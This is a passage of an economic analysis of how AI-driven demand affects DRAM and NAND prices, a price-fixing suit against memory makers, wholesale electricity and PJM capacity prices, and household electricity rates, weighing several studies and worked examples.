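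- Micron announced the closure of its consumer brand, Crucial, in December 2025, and Samsung and Micron delayed or halted new plants, although prices were at record levels.
- All three decided to leave DDR4 within the same quarter, while many customers still used it.
- In January 2026 all three began asking customers nearly identical questions before selling to them. Wise wrote that these "strongly support a plausible inference of conspiracy".

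The companies blamed booming AI demand and called the suit a "repackaged version" of one that an appeals court had already rejected, according to Law360's *Samsung, Other Chipmakers Want Price-Fixing Suit Tossed*. Several of the allegations have innocent explanations. *Inside the history of DRAM price-fixing lawsuits* (James, 2026) noted that the production cuts came during the worst downturn in a decade, and that Samsung cut production months after the others. A seller who fears hoarding also has reason to ask what customers want the chips for. But Samsung and SK Hynix have pleaded guilty to fixing DRAM prices before, in a case that TechSpot's *Samsung, Micron, and SK Hynix are accused of conspiring* (2026) dates to 1998–2002.

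Accounts of the complaint differ on the size of the price rise. LitNews gives 697 percent over 18 months, while Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron sued over alleged DRAM price fixing* gives roughly 700 percent over four years. Prices fell sharply in 2022 and 2023, so the size of the increase to be explained depends heavily on the starting date.

Deloitte expects the three companies to spend nearly 340 percent more on plants and equipment in 2027 than in 2024, which seems inconsistent with an agreement never to expand. But much of that money goes into HBM and newer processes, and the spending comes late. The three could also have limited their supply of ordinary memory without any agreement, because each knew that more output would lower its own prices. TrendForce named "profit-first supplier strategies" alongside AI demand as a cause of the shortage in *2026 Memory Price Forecast*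 (2025).

AI demand and restricted supply can both be responsible for the same part of a price increase. As an invented example, suppose a memory price index rose from 100 to 450, but would have reached only 250 if sellers had competed harder, and only 130 if supply had been restricted without the AI boom. Without AI, the index would be 320 points lower, or 91 percent of the rise. Without the restriction, it would be 200 points lower, or 57 percent. A court that awards damages needs the second figure. If companies could defend themselves just by showing that the first is large, nobody could win a price-fixing case during a boom.

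### What could replace the harvest weather

Residual attribution is easy to apply to memory and gives a large estimate. *The Kernel's Write* (2026) notes that the cost of DRAM per bit had not fallen for more than a decade before the AI surge, which suggests a flat price as the counterfactual. If the price would instead have fallen by 20 percent, the increase to explain rises only from 350 percentage points to 370. But the method then has to divide those points between AI, stockpiling and suppliers' behavior without measurements to subtract.

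An economist could instead estimate elasticities using factory accidents in place of the weather. A fire at SK Hynix's factory in Wuxi, China, in 2013 and an earthquake in Taiwan in 2024 interrupted DRAM production. If such an accident removes 5 percent of world output and the price rises 25 percent more than forecasters had expected, the combined elasticity of buyers and the other suppliers is 0.2. But these accidents are rare, and buyers with several weeks of chips in storage can wait out a short interruption, which makes demand look more flexible than it would be in a lasting shortage.

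The closest equivalent to the harvest is the manufacturing yield, the proportion of chips on a wafer that work. When a company moves to a new process, its yield can be unexpectedly good or bad, which changes output without changing demand. These surprises happen much more often than earthquakes, but companies keep their yields secret, so outside economists can't use them.

Tests of new kinds of HBM might be even more useful. Buyers of AI chips must approve each new version before they accept it. TrendForce (2026) wrote that the speed of Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, an AI processor, would depend on whether one such version, HBM4e, passed on schedule. If a manufacturer's HBM fails for technical reasons, the manufacturer has spare wafers for ordinary memory, and the effect on the price of DDR5 would show fairly directly how HBM production affects other buyers. An economist would have to allow for other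 manufacturers filling the gap, and for HBM wafers already too far along to be switched to ordinary memory.

Shortages of other server parts can help researchers measure how strongly memory supply responds to changes in demand. For example, a delay at a processor factory reduces the demand for memory but doesn't affect how much memory manufacturers can make, so researchers could compare memory prices before and after the delay. Processor supply did affect demand in the fourth quarter of 2026, when cloud companies ordered more memory because more server processors had become available, according to 蘇. In 2026 the comparison would probably have shown almost no supply response, since the memory factories were full.

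The storage model that Carter and colleagues used for maize is harder to apply to DRAM, because it relies on futures prices and DRAM has little futures trading. Published forecasts could partly replace futures prices. If prices jump in the week when TrendForce raises its estimate of server shipments, expectations probably contributed. But forecasters also raise their estimates because prices have risen, and they sell their forecasts to the companies that negotiate DRAM contracts.

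Carter and colleagues also had 45 years of data on a crop that hardly changed. A memory type lasts perhaps ten years, and buyers choose between generations, as Siebert (2010) emphasized in *Learning-by-Doing and Cannibalization Effects at Multi-Vintage Firms*, a study of how new chips take sales from older ones. Siebert and Zulehner (2008) modeled the industry in *The Impact of Innovation and Market Demand on Market Structure*, using quarterly data on individual companies from 1974 to 2004. But no one was buying memory for AI servers then, and more companies were selling it, so an elasticity estimated from those years would be a poor guide to 2026.

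The price data are another weak point. Kenneth Flamm found in an early study of DRAM that the most common source of prices was a consulting firm's estimates, and collected individual transactions instead. Most of the figures for 2026 also come from research firms, and the figures don't always agree. Han's industry sources expected supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two or three quarters, while TrendForce expected shipments to keep growing in the fourth quarter. Both could be right if Han's sources meant the memory left for customers without long-term contracts.

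A sound estimate would need the price, date and terms of individual contracts, the number of wafers each company started for each product, yields, the stocks held by buyers as well as manufacturers, and some way to tell which servers run AI. The lawsuit may reveal some of this data. If it continues, the plaintiffs can demand internal records, and their economists will have to account for AI demand when they estimate what memory would have cost without the alleged agreement. The first careful attribution may therefore come from an expert witness. The companies' formal answers are due on December 7, 2026, so such an estimate is probably years away.

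### How new factories could reverse the effect

The shortage has made memory extremely profitable. TechInsights expects the three manufacturers to have about $300 billion of free cash flow from DRAM in 2026, 65 percent more than in the whole previous decade. Some of that will pay for new factories. TrendForce expects them to add substantial output in 2028, while Deloitte cites estimates of 2029 or 2030. TrendForce expects prices to keep rising until then. Its quarterly figures for 2027, which EconoTimes published, imply a rise of 8 to 31 percent over the year.

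When the factories open, AI demand could even lower the price of memory instead of raising it. Suppose the world can make 100 units of memory and AI takes 25, which leaves 75 for everyone else. The high price leads manufacturers to build capacity for another 30 units that they would not have built without AI. If AI still takes 25, other buyers now have 105 units, compared with 100 if the boom had never happened, so memory is cheaper for them. If AI demand has doubled to 50 in the meantime, they have only 80, and memory is still expensive.

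NAND flash, the memory used for storage, may show how this works. AI demand made it expensive too, and in March TrendForce forecast that contract prices would rise 70 to 75 percent in the second quarter of 2026. By July it expected new plants and weak consumer demand to push prices down in the second half of 2027. But on December 1, Edaily reported that NAND prices had already fallen, for the first time in 23 months. One month is not much evidence, and DRAM prices may take longer to fall because so many DRAM wafers go to HBM. Still, AI companies were buying large amounts of NAND when its price fell, so strong AI demand doesn't guarantee that memory prices will keep rising.

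## Wholesale electricity and capacity prices

Buyers can stockpile memory chips, but storing electricity is expensive, so power plants have to produce almost exactly what customers use at every moment. A data center's effect on prices therefore depends on when and where it uses power, as well as how much it uses in a year. Economists also have better data on electricity than on memory. The hourly output of most American plants that burn fuel is public, and the largest grid has an independent monitor that can rerun its auctions.

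### How the costliest plant sets the hourly price

In most of the country, a grid operator runs a market for each hour. Generators offer power at a price, and the operator accepts offers from the cheapest upward until supply meets demand. Every accepted generator receives the price of the most expensive accepted offer.

Suppose a region has 10 gigawatts of wind, solar and nuclear plants that cost almost nothing to run, 10 gigawatts of coal and efficient gas plants that cost $30 per megawatt-hour, 4 gigawatts of older gas plants at $50, and 1 gigawatt of oil plants at $350. On a mild night, customers need 18 gigawatts and the price is $30. Adding a data center that uses 1 gigawatt doesn't change the price. On a hot afternoon, customers need 23.5 gigawatts and the price is $50. The same data center raises demand to 24.5 gigawatts, so the operator has to start the oil plants and the price of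 all power rises to $350.

If this happens in 50 hours of the year and the data center has no effect in the other 8,710, the average price rises by about $1.70. If the data center could switch off in those 50 hours, it would not affect the average price.

These costs are realistic. In *Processing Power*, Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) calculated average running costs in 2025 of $31 per megawatt-hour for American coal units, $47 for gas and $356 for oil. Some gas units cost as little as $14 per megawatt-hour to run and others more than $500.

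The location of demand affects wholesale prices because power lines have limited capacity. Once the lines into a region are full, the region has to get any additional power from its own plants, even if cheaper ones elsewhere are idle.

### The Dallas Fed model

Kay, Reaser and Taylor estimated how data centers have affected wholesale electricity prices nationwide in a working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. Two of them also worked on the bank's inflation estimate. They started with government records of hourly output from 3,368 fuel-burning generating units. They estimated each unit's cost of producing one more megawatt-hour by multiplying the fuel it needs by the fuel price, then adding the cost of maintenance and pollution permits. They reduced each unit's capacity to allow for planned maintenance and simulated breakdowns by taking units offline at random.

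For every hour from January 2021 to September 2025, the model then finds the cheapest way to produce what each region's fuel-burning plants actually produced. The model's price is the cost of producing one more megawatt-hour. The economists subtracted the power that data centers used, solved the model again, and compared the two prices.

The economists had to estimate how much power data centers used, because only about two thirds of the sites had a published maximum and none published how much of it they used. They tried four versions. In one, every data center runs at full power all the time. Two use average utilization rates reported by the industry, with the power either spread evenly over the day or concentrated in business hours. In the lowest, data centers use half as much power as in the evenly spread version.

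According to the March 2026 version, data centers had raised wholesale prices by an average of 2 to 6 percent nationwide. By late 2025, the increase was $0.50 to $2.00 per megawatt-hour. It was about $5, or more than 10 percent, in the region covering Virginia and the Carolinas, and about $4 in the Pacific Northwest. In Texas, which had the second most data centers, it was less than $1, probably because companies had built many new power plants there.

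The largest national effect, $1 to $5, came in the summer of 2022, before most of the AI boom. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made natural gas expensive, so each additional gas plant needed to supply data centers raised electricity prices more. Data centers and expensive gas each increased the other's effect on prices.

The economists also calculated where data centers would go if only the running cost of power plants mattered. The Virginia and Carolinas region's share of the country's data center computing would fall from 39 percent in 2024 and 2025 to less than 1 percent, while Texas's share would rise from 12 percent to 49 percent. Companies have good reasons to prefer Virginia, such as its fiber-optic cables and nearby customers, but much of the price effect comes from that choice of location.

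### How the estimate changed

In October 2026, Kay and colleagues published a revision with quite different results.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regions | 22, with power flows between them fixed | 23, trading over lines of limited capacity |
| National price effect by 2025 | 2–6% | 6.9% |
| Largest regional effect reported | Over 10%, Virginia and the Carolinas | 15.0%, northern Virginia |
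| National price effect in 2028, moderate or preferred scenario | About 20% | 12.3% |

The March version held power flows between regions constant, so removing a data center could reduce output only at plants in the same region. In reality, if Virginia needed less power, some plants in neighboring states would also produce less. Holding the flows constant makes the estimated local effect too large for regions that import power and too small for those that export it. The revised model lets the flows change, which shifts part of the price effect to regions with few data centers.

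Trade alone probably doesn't explain why the national effect for 2025 rose. In a test in the March version, the economists merged neighboring regions and removed the limits on lines between them, which made the national effect smaller. Other inputs have probably changed too, perhaps including how much power data centers use. The two regional figures also cover different areas, and the effect should be smaller across all of Virginia and the Carolinas than in northern Virginia alone, where the data centers are.

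The new estimate for 2025, 6.9 percent, lies outside the old range. That range covered only the uncertainty about how much power data centers used, and Kay and colleagues had warned that it did not give formal bounds. A version from late April still gave 2 to 6 percent, and another abstract of the same paper gave 3 to 5 percent. Because a change to the model moved the estimate this much, the new figure is less certain than its decimal place suggests.

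The March model leaves out several things that affect actual prices. Its generators offer power at cost, while real ones may ask for more when supplies are tight. It also omits the cost of starting a plant, limits on how fast plants can change their output, and congestion on power lines within a region. The correlation between the modeled and actual hourly output of individual plants was 0.63, which the economists considered normal for such models. The simulations of the past use the same power plants with and without data centers, so they estimate what would happen if data centers suddenly vanished, not what would have happened if they had never been built.

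### Payments to plants that would have run anyway

The revised paper found that about half of the increase in payments to generators is a transfer to plants that would have run even without the data centers. This happens because the market pays every plant the same price. Suppose a region uses 20 gigawatts at $30 per megawatt-hour, and a data center adds 1 gigawatt and raises the price to $32. Hourly payments rise from $600,000 to $672,000. The data center pays $32,000, roughly the cost of producing its power. The other customers pay $40,000 more for the same electricity as before, and this money goes to plants whose costs haven't changed.

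In the March version, the transfer was smaller. In a mid-range scenario, data centers increased payments to fuel-burning plants by $34.4 billion between 2021 and September 2025, of which $12.6 billion, or 37 percent, was additional profit. That calculation left out nuclear, wind and solar plants, which also receive the higher price, so including them would raise the profit share.

About $7 billion of the $12.6 billion arose in regions without a competitive wholesale market. Utilities there generally own their power plants, and regulators set rates based on cost. The economists expected this money to return to customers eventually, so the generators would not keep it.

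### Congestion near new data centers

*Data Center Entry and U.S. Electricity Prices* (2026), by Angela Ryu and Shon Hiatt of the University of Southern California, compares similar places with and without a new data center, which Bloomberg's map did not do. *Rising Electricity Rates*, a brief that Hiatt co-wrote for the energy research group NCEA, describes their method and results.

The price at a node, a single point on the grid, has three parts. The energy part is the cost of generating power for the whole system, the congestion part reflects full power lines nearby, and the loss part covers electricity that turns into heat in the wires. Ryu and Hiatt studied California's nodes between 2020 and 2025. Using difference-in-differences, they compared the change in price at nodes where data centers opened with the change at similar nodes without them. A general rise in gas costs would affect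 prices in both groups, so the comparison would cancel it out.

In the year after a node's first data center opened, the congestion part of the price rose by $2.30 per megawatt-hour more than at the comparison nodes. The average across all openings, including those at nodes that already had a data center, was $1.45. If power costs $50 per megawatt-hour, $2.30 is less than 5 percent of the price. Some of the data centers counted as first were only the first since 2020, so the effect at a node that had never had one could be different.

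The same method also cancels out any grid-wide effect data centers have on prices. California has one energy price for the whole grid in each hour, so if a data center raises that price, it rises equally at the comparison nodes. The $2.30 is therefore a local effect on top of any grid-wide one. It can't be compared directly with the Dallas Fed's estimates, which ignore congestion within a region.

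Ryu and Hiatt also compared 55 larger price zones in four other markets, covering about 30 states. After allowing for gas prices, they found that the total price rose by $3.44 in the year after a data center opened, and the energy part by $5.43. The effects on congestion and losses were not statistically significant. This comparison is harder to interpret. If all zones in a market share the energy price, comparing them can't show an effect on it, so the $5.43 must come largely from differences between markets or years. Markets and years also differ in weather and plant closures.

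### How PJM buys capacity

Some grid operators also pay power plants for promising to be available. PJM, an eastern grid operator, forecasts the highest demand in a future year, adds a reserve, and holds an auction for that much capacity. The winning plants receive a daily payment per megawatt regardless of how much they run. PJM discounts each plant's capacity according to how reliably that type of plant performs in an emergency.

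PJM draws the demand curve for this auction itself, under rules that the federal regulator has approved, instead of building it from customers' bids. The curve sets a high price when plants offer less capacity than required, and lower prices as the surplus grows. The auction price is where the curve meets the plants' offers.

PJM's capacity price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to $269.92 for the following year. Pennsylvania's governor then agreed with PJM on a price cap of about $325 and a floor of about $175. According to PJM (2026), the limits now cover four auctions. The price has reached the cap in all three of those held so far.

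PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) shows how little supply responds to these prices. In the auction for 2021/22, 12 percent of the capacity from plants and from customers offering to cut their use went unsold. In the July 2026 auction for 2028/29, less than 1 percent did. When PJM simulated the 2028/29 auction without the price cap and floor, the price rose by 71 percent, to $554.72, but supply rose by only 77 megawatts, or 0.06 percent. That implies a supply elasticity of about 0.001, compared with 0.11 for the world's staple crops.

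The simulation used the offers that plants had made, and PJM doesn't know how these would have differed without the cap. Timing also limited supply. PJM normally holds these auctions more than three years in advance, but it held this one 23 months before the capacity was due, and few companies can build a power plant that quickly, whatever the price.

### The auctions without data centers

Monitoring Analytics (2026), PJM's independent market monitor, estimates the effect of data centers by rerunning the capacity auctions without data centers in the demand forecast. This lowers the amount of capacity that PJM has to buy, and the monitor calculates the new price and total cost. Its estimate of what data centers added is the actual cost minus this new cost.

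| Delivery year, from June | Price per megawatt-day | Total cost | Added by data centers | Share of total cost | Increase over cost without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 63% | 174% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% | 82% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% | 66% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% | 62% |

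The estimate for 2028/29 comes from *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026). Data centers added $29.4 billion to the cost of the four auctions, or 46 percent of the $63.6 billion total.

The share of the cost attributed to data centers has fallen every year, although data centers keep growing. The price cap probably explains much of this, because it limits the actual price but lowers the price without data centers much less, if at all. In PJM's simulation without the cap and floor, the 2028/29 auction costs $29.7 billion. If the auction would still have cost $10.1 billion without data centers, they would have added $19.6 billion, or 66 percent of the total. This calculation is rough because the floor may have kept the cost without data centers from falling further.

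Most of the added cost came from data centers that did not yet exist. Of the $6.5 billion for 2027/28, about $6.2 billion was for data centers that companies might open by then, according to Utility Dive. Across the first three auctions, this forecast demand accounted for $21.3 billion. As with maize in 2006, the price rose before the new buyers arrived. Maize merchants who misjudged demand lost their own money, whereas PJM's electricity customers pay for the capacity even if the data centers never open.

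The cost assigned to existing data centers can depend on the order in which the monitor removes demand, so these figures don't show that those data centers had almost no effect. The monitor removed the forecast demand while leaving existing data centers in place. Removing the first few gigawatts from a tight market lowers the price most, and removing more has less effect once there is a surplus. If the monitor had removed existing data centers first, it might have assigned much more of the cost to them.

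Data centers accounted for 5,100 of the 5,250 megawatts of growth in forecast peak demand before the 2027/28 auction, according to Calpine Energy Solutions (2025). Howland (2026) reports in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* that in November 2026 the monitor and state advocates for electricity customers urged PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centers from its demand forecast. They warned that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily.

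The reruns are also limited because, like the Dallas Fed's simulations of past years, they assume the same power plants with or without data centers. The monitor acknowledged that supply would eventually have become tight even without data centers, but argued in comments quoted by RTO Insider that this would have happened slowly enough for companies to respond. The totals also overstate what customers pay, because some utilities own plants or have contracts at other prices. PJM makes the same point about its $16.4 billion.

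### Several causes that each explain most of the rise

The consulting firm E3 divided up the first big increase, from $29 to $270 per megawatt-day, differently. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026) attributed $121 of it to higher expected peak demand, $89 to plants closing faster than new ones opened, and $82 to changes in the auction's rules. PJM had changed the rules after gas plants failed in a winter storm, giving those plants less credit for reliability and aiming for a larger reserve. Two smaller factors lowered the price by $24 and $26.

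By this account, higher demand caused about half of the increase. Beer and colleagues wrote that data centers made up about 93 percent of demand growth, so data centers would account for around $113, or 47 percent, of the increase. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, paid for the report and reviewed it before publication, though E3 says the conclusions are its own.

The monitor's $9.3 billion is about 75 percent of the increase in the auction's total cost, from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion. Part of that increase came from the Virginia utility Dominion joining the auction. The monitor's estimate differs from E3's partly because the monitor removed all data centers, while E3 removed only one year's growth in demand. E3 also reconstructed the market from public data and averaged each cause's effect over all possible orderings of the causes, whereas the monitor left every other cause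 in place. Whether a study averages in this way matters a great deal when supply barely responds to price.

In an invented auction, plants offer everything they have at any price, so the price depends only on how much capacity is left over after the requirement:

| Spare capacity | Price |
|---|---|
| 5 gigawatts | $30 |
| 3 gigawatts | $30 |
| 1 gigawatt | $70 |
| 1 gigawatt too little | $270 |

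The auction starts with 5 gigawatts to spare. Then data centers add 2 gigawatts of demand, owners close 2 gigawatts of old plants, and a rule change means another 2 gigawatts no longer count. The price rises from $30 to $270.

Without the data centers, there would have been 1 gigawatt to spare and the price would have been $70. They therefore account for $200 of the $240 increase, or 83 percent. The closures and the rule change each account for the same amount, so the three shares add up to 250 percent, even though each correctly gives the effect of removing that cause alone. Averaging each cause's contribution over every order in which the three could be added gives each one $80, or a third. If a price of $70 had been enough to bring in plenty of new plants, the price would have stopped there, and removing any one cause would not have changed it.

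Monitoring Analytics' *Analysis of the 2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Part B* (2024) notes that the results of its single-cause reruns can't simply be added together. This is easy to forget when estimates come from different organizations. In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) estimate that errors in PJM's modeling cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells research on data centers and power. Monitoring Analytics attributed $16.6 billion to data centers in the first two auctions, which cover roughly the same period and cost $30.8 billion. Adding the two estimates would leave about $2 billion for two years of capacity on the whole grid. Both could be approximately right, but only if they count much of the same money.

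E3 is therefore right that data centers were one of several causes, but this doesn't mean that capacity would have been nearly as expensive without them. Some of the other causes may themselves be partly due to data centers. New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) found that uncertainty about data center growth, along with possible changes to the auction's rules, was discouraging investment in new plants. PJM blamed its 2027/28 shortfall on the surge in data center demand and problems in global supply chains.

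### Energy and capacity together

Capacity made up 17.1 percent of the cost of wholesale power in PJM in the first half of 2026, while energy, the power itself, made up 63.5 percent, according to PJM's market monitor (Monitoring Analytics, 2026). Utility Dive (2026) reported the monitor's estimate that data centers accounted for $10.48 per megawatt-hour through the capacity market alone, or 9 percent of the wholesale price from January to July.

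The Dallas Fed's estimates give a rough idea of the rest. If data centers raised PJM's energy price by 6.9 percent, as they did nationally, this adds about 4 percent of the total wholesale price. At the 15.0 percent estimated for northern Virginia, it adds about 8 percent. Data centers would then account for roughly 13 to 17 percent of PJM's wholesale power costs, not counting new power lines.

Data centers would account for a larger share of the recent increase, but probably not all of it. Energy costs in PJM rose 47.7 percent between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Even if the whole 15.0 percent effect had occurred in that one year and across the entire grid, it would account for only about 40 percent of the increase. The effect may have been larger in the cold months of early 2026, when the grid needed its most expensive plants. The monitor wrote that data centers had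 not caused all of the increase even in capacity costs.

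## Electricity rates paid by households

Data centers can make wholesale power more expensive and still lower the rate that households pay. Only about half of the retail rate covers wholesale power. Most of the rest covers poles, wires, substations and other things that cost about the same however much electricity people use. A large new customer helps to pay for them. Researchers disagree about which effect has been larger, and it probably differs between regions and years.

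### When new load lowers the average rate

Suppose that a utility has fixed costs of F dollars a year and pays c for each kilowatt-hour it supplies. If it sells Q kilowatt-hours, the average rate that covers its costs is

(F + cQ) / Q = F/Q + c.

Higher sales (Q) spread fixed costs (F) over more kilowatt-hours, so the rate falls if F and the cost of power per kilowatt-hour (c) stay the same. With fixed costs of $800 million, power at 4 cents per kilowatt-hour and sales of 10 billion kilowatt-hours, the rate is 12 cents. A data center that uses another 1 billion kilowatt-hours lowers the rate by 6 percent, to 11.3 cents.

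But F and c may also change. Suppose the data center needs new power lines that cost $50 million a year, and its demand pushes the wholesale price from 4 to 5 cents. The utility must then collect $1.4 billion from sales of 11 billion kilowatt-hours, so the rate rises to 12.7 cents, 6 percent more than before.

The general rule compares added cost with average cost. If total costs are C, and the new load adds ΔC to costs and ΔQ to sales, the average rate falls when

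ΔC/ΔQ < C/Q.

In the first example, each added kilowatt-hour costs 4 cents, well below the average of 12. In the second, it costs 20 cents: 5 for the data center's own power, 5 for the new lines, and 10 because existing customers now pay one cent more for each of the 10 billion kilowatt-hours they were already using.

If the utility needs no new lines, the average rate falls as long as the percentage rise in the wholesale price, divided by the percentage rise in load, is less than the ratio of fixed costs to power costs. That ratio is 8 to 4 in the example, so the average rate falls if each 1 percent of new load raises the wholesale price by less than about 2 percent.

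In the March version of their wholesale study, Kay and colleagues called the effect of data centers on fixed costs ambiguous, because the grid needs expensive upgrades but more sales help to pay for them. In the October revision, they derived "sufficient statistics", a few measurable quantities that determine when load growth lowers retail rates.

Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, argue that the cost of supplying additional electricity has been below the average cost almost everywhere in the United States. On a grid with spare capacity, a new customer adds only the running cost of power plants. In the Northeast, wholesale power cost about 4 cents per kilowatt-hour between 2014 and 2016, while the average retail rate was above 10 cents. If there is no spare capacity, the customer also adds the cost of a new plant. Watten and colleagues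 estimate this at about 2 cents per kilowatt-hour for an efficient gas plant, or a little under 4 cents after allowing for the recent turbine shortage and a 15 percent reserve. Adding the higher estimate to the wholesale cost gives about 8 cents, which is still below the average retail rate.

This calculation leaves out the higher payments to power plants that were already running, which Watten and colleagues expect in competitive markets when demand grows a lot. PJM is such a market, so the calculation is least reliable in the region where people worry most about data centers.

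### The EPRI estimate for 2015 to 2024

Watten and colleagues then estimated how data centers had affected household rates. Two of the three researchers work at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit research organization. The team compared the contiguous states from 2015 to 2024, using federal data on what households paid for electricity and how much they bought. Their data center records, from S&P Global, showed 21.3 gigawatts of new capacity over the decade, excluding cryptocurrency mines.

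A simple comparison of electricity rates across states could mislead because developers look for cheap power. If they build where rates would have stayed low anyway, data centers will appear to lower rates. Data centers could also appear to raise rates, since utilities that can connect them quickly may have spent more on their grids.

To deal with this, Watten and colleagues used the total length of highway planned for each state under the 1947 federal interstate plan as an instrumental variable. Fiber-optic cables tend to follow those highways and data centers need fiber, so states with more planned highway attracted more data centers for reasons unrelated to recent electricity prices. The comparison controls for each state's population and economic output, which highways may also have affected.

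They found that doubling data center capacity lowered residential rates by 3.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.4 to 12.1 percent. For 2019 to 2024 alone, the effect was about half as large. The effects on commercial and industrial rates were also smaller.

The 3.5 percent figure is slightly too high for a doubling of capacity. The estimated elasticity is −0.035, so 1 percent more capacity lowers the rate by 0.035 percent. Compounded, a doubling lowers it by 2.4 percent.

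They also wrote that data center capacity in the average customer's state grew 160 percent between 2019 and 2024, lowering rates by 6 percent. But the 160 percent is a difference of 1.6 on a scale that is almost a natural logarithm, so capacity grew to about five times its earlier level. For growth of that size, the estimate for the whole decade gives a reduction of roughly 6 percent, while the estimate for 2019 to 2024 gives about 3 percent.

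### Problems with the highway instrument

The method rests on the demanding assumption that the 1947 plan affects today's household rates only through data centers and factors the comparison accounts for. Pennsylvania, for example, has more interstate highway than New Jersey, but it also has a lot of natural gas. If states with more highway tend to have cheaper fuel or lower construction costs than their neighbors, the method will wrongly attribute the resulting difference in rates to data centers.

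A state's highway length under the plan also never changes, so Watten and colleagues couldn't make the usual adjustment for all permanent differences between states. They instead compared states within 16 regions. California, Florida, New York and Texas are each a separate region, so they contribute almost nothing to the highway comparison, even though Texas has more data centers than any state except Virginia.

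When they looked at changes from one year to the next, the estimated effect was zero, and the confidence interval ruled out all but tiny effects. They concluded that data centers take time to lower rates. That may be true, because regulators adjust rates slowly. But the results would look the same if states with long highways had always had lower rates. Checking whether highway length already predicted rates in the 1990s would help tell these explanations apart.

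The instrument is also fairly weak, scoring 7.9 on a standard measure of strength where researchers usually want at least 10. Watten and colleagues used a confidence interval that remains valid with weak instruments, so this weakness is less of a concern than the possibility that highways might affect rates in other ways.

Like Ryu and Hiatt's comparison of places on California's grid, this one misses any price increase that neighbors share. In a short summary for EPRI, Watten and colleagues reported no evidence of effects across state borders, but the test could not have detected an effect of any plausible size. The highway instrument was very weak in that test, with a strength of only 0.7, and the confidence interval was unbounded in both directions.

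EPRI gets much of its money from electric utilities, which earn profits on what they build and so benefit when demand grows. This is a reason to look closely at the study, but the price data are public and the paper reports the results that weaken its case. The evidence gives good reason to doubt that data centers caused large increases in household rates before 2025, but it is much weaker evidence that data centers lowered rates by 3.5 percent or any other particular amount.

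### Comparisons of states and counties

Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2025), in *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, had already found that rates and electricity demand tended to move in opposite directions. According to Energy Central's publication of the same title, average retail prices rose about 23 percent from 2019 to 2024, with much of the increase due to general inflation. Prices rose fastest in states where utilities were selling less electricity, partly because customers had installed solar panels.

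These are correlations, and cause and effect may run in both directions. A utility that loses sales has to spread the cost of its wires over fewer kilowatt-hours, which raises rates. But high rates also reduce sales by encouraging people to install solar panels and factories to move away. In California, average rates rose nearly 40 percent in a few years, mainly because of wildfire costs. That increase is little evidence of how data centers affect rates, yet it strengthens the correlation because the state added few of them relative to its size. In Virginia, where data centers use more than 20 percent of the electricity, Watten and colleagues found increases close to the national average.

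According to Beer and colleagues, the Berkeley researchers did not find the pattern in the PJM region. In slides on the work, Berkeley Lab and Brattle wrote that load growth had tended to lower retail prices, but that it was unclear how far this would continue. Wiser (2025) summed up the question as "It could go either way" in *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices*.

Studies of counties have found increases. Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng of Georgia Tech compared counties before and after their first data center opened with counties that had none. In places where they could measure the effect cleanly, electricity prices rose by about 5 percent, according to Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?*

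A data center's effect on household rates is hard to measure by comparing counties, because one utility often serves many of them. If a utility charges the same rates in four counties and raises them by 4 percent in response to a data center in one, comparing that county with the other three shows no effect. If the utility serves only half of the comparison counties, and rates in the others do not change, the measured effect is 2 percent.

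When two utilities serve the same county, the county's recorded price is an average of their prices, even if only one serves the data center. Restricting the study to clearer cases helps, but those places may not be typical. A utility that serves a single county is probably small, so one data center can change its costs a lot.

Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, criticized Yue and Zeng's comparison because developers choose where to build. A county that attracts a data center might have grown and needed new power lines anyway. Alvarez and colleagues instead predicted data center growth from each county's distance to a long-distance fiber connection and its share of the country's urban college population in 1980, combined with the growth of data centers abroad. They compared 1995 with several later years up to 2020 and found that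 data centers raised electricity prices. In a later abstract, they added that these effects "emerge later".

This method has a weakness similar to the highway instrument's. Growth abroad is the same for every American county, so all the differences between counties come from fiber and the 1980 college population. Alvarez and colleagues have to assume that well-connected counties and college towns would otherwise have had the same price changes as everywhere else.

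Both their study and EPRI's use access to fiber to predict where data centers go, but they reach opposite conclusions. Some of the difference may be real, since one study covers all customers from 1995 to 2020 and the other covers households from 2015 to 2024. But places with good fiber differ from other places in many ways, so at least one of the studies may be measuring the effect of something besides data centers.

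### How wholesale prices can rise without raising rates

Kay and colleagues' revised wholesale estimate can be reconciled fairly easily with EPRI's result. Suppose the average retail rate is 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, half for wholesale power and half for fixed costs. Data centers used about 4.5 percent of American electricity in 2024 and, by the revised estimate, had raised wholesale prices by 6.9 percent by 2025. Without them, other customers would have paid about 5.6 cents for power instead of 6, but 6.3 cents for fixed costs instead of 6, because those costs would have been spread over fewer sales. The rate would have been 11.9 cents, so data centers raised it by only about 1 percent.

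If wholesale power makes up a third of the rate instead of half, the same calculation shows data centers lowering the rate by about 1 percent. The calculation also assumes that data centers needed no new lines and paid the average contribution to fixed costs. With a wholesale effect of this size, it is uncertain whether data centers raised or lowered household rates nationally.

Data centers are more likely to raise household rates in PJM, where capacity has also become expensive. If they account for 13 to 17 percent of PJM's wholesale costs, and those costs make up half of the retail rate, data centers would have to use about 12 to 15 percent of the region's electricity to offset their effect on rates. The share would be higher if they needed new power lines.

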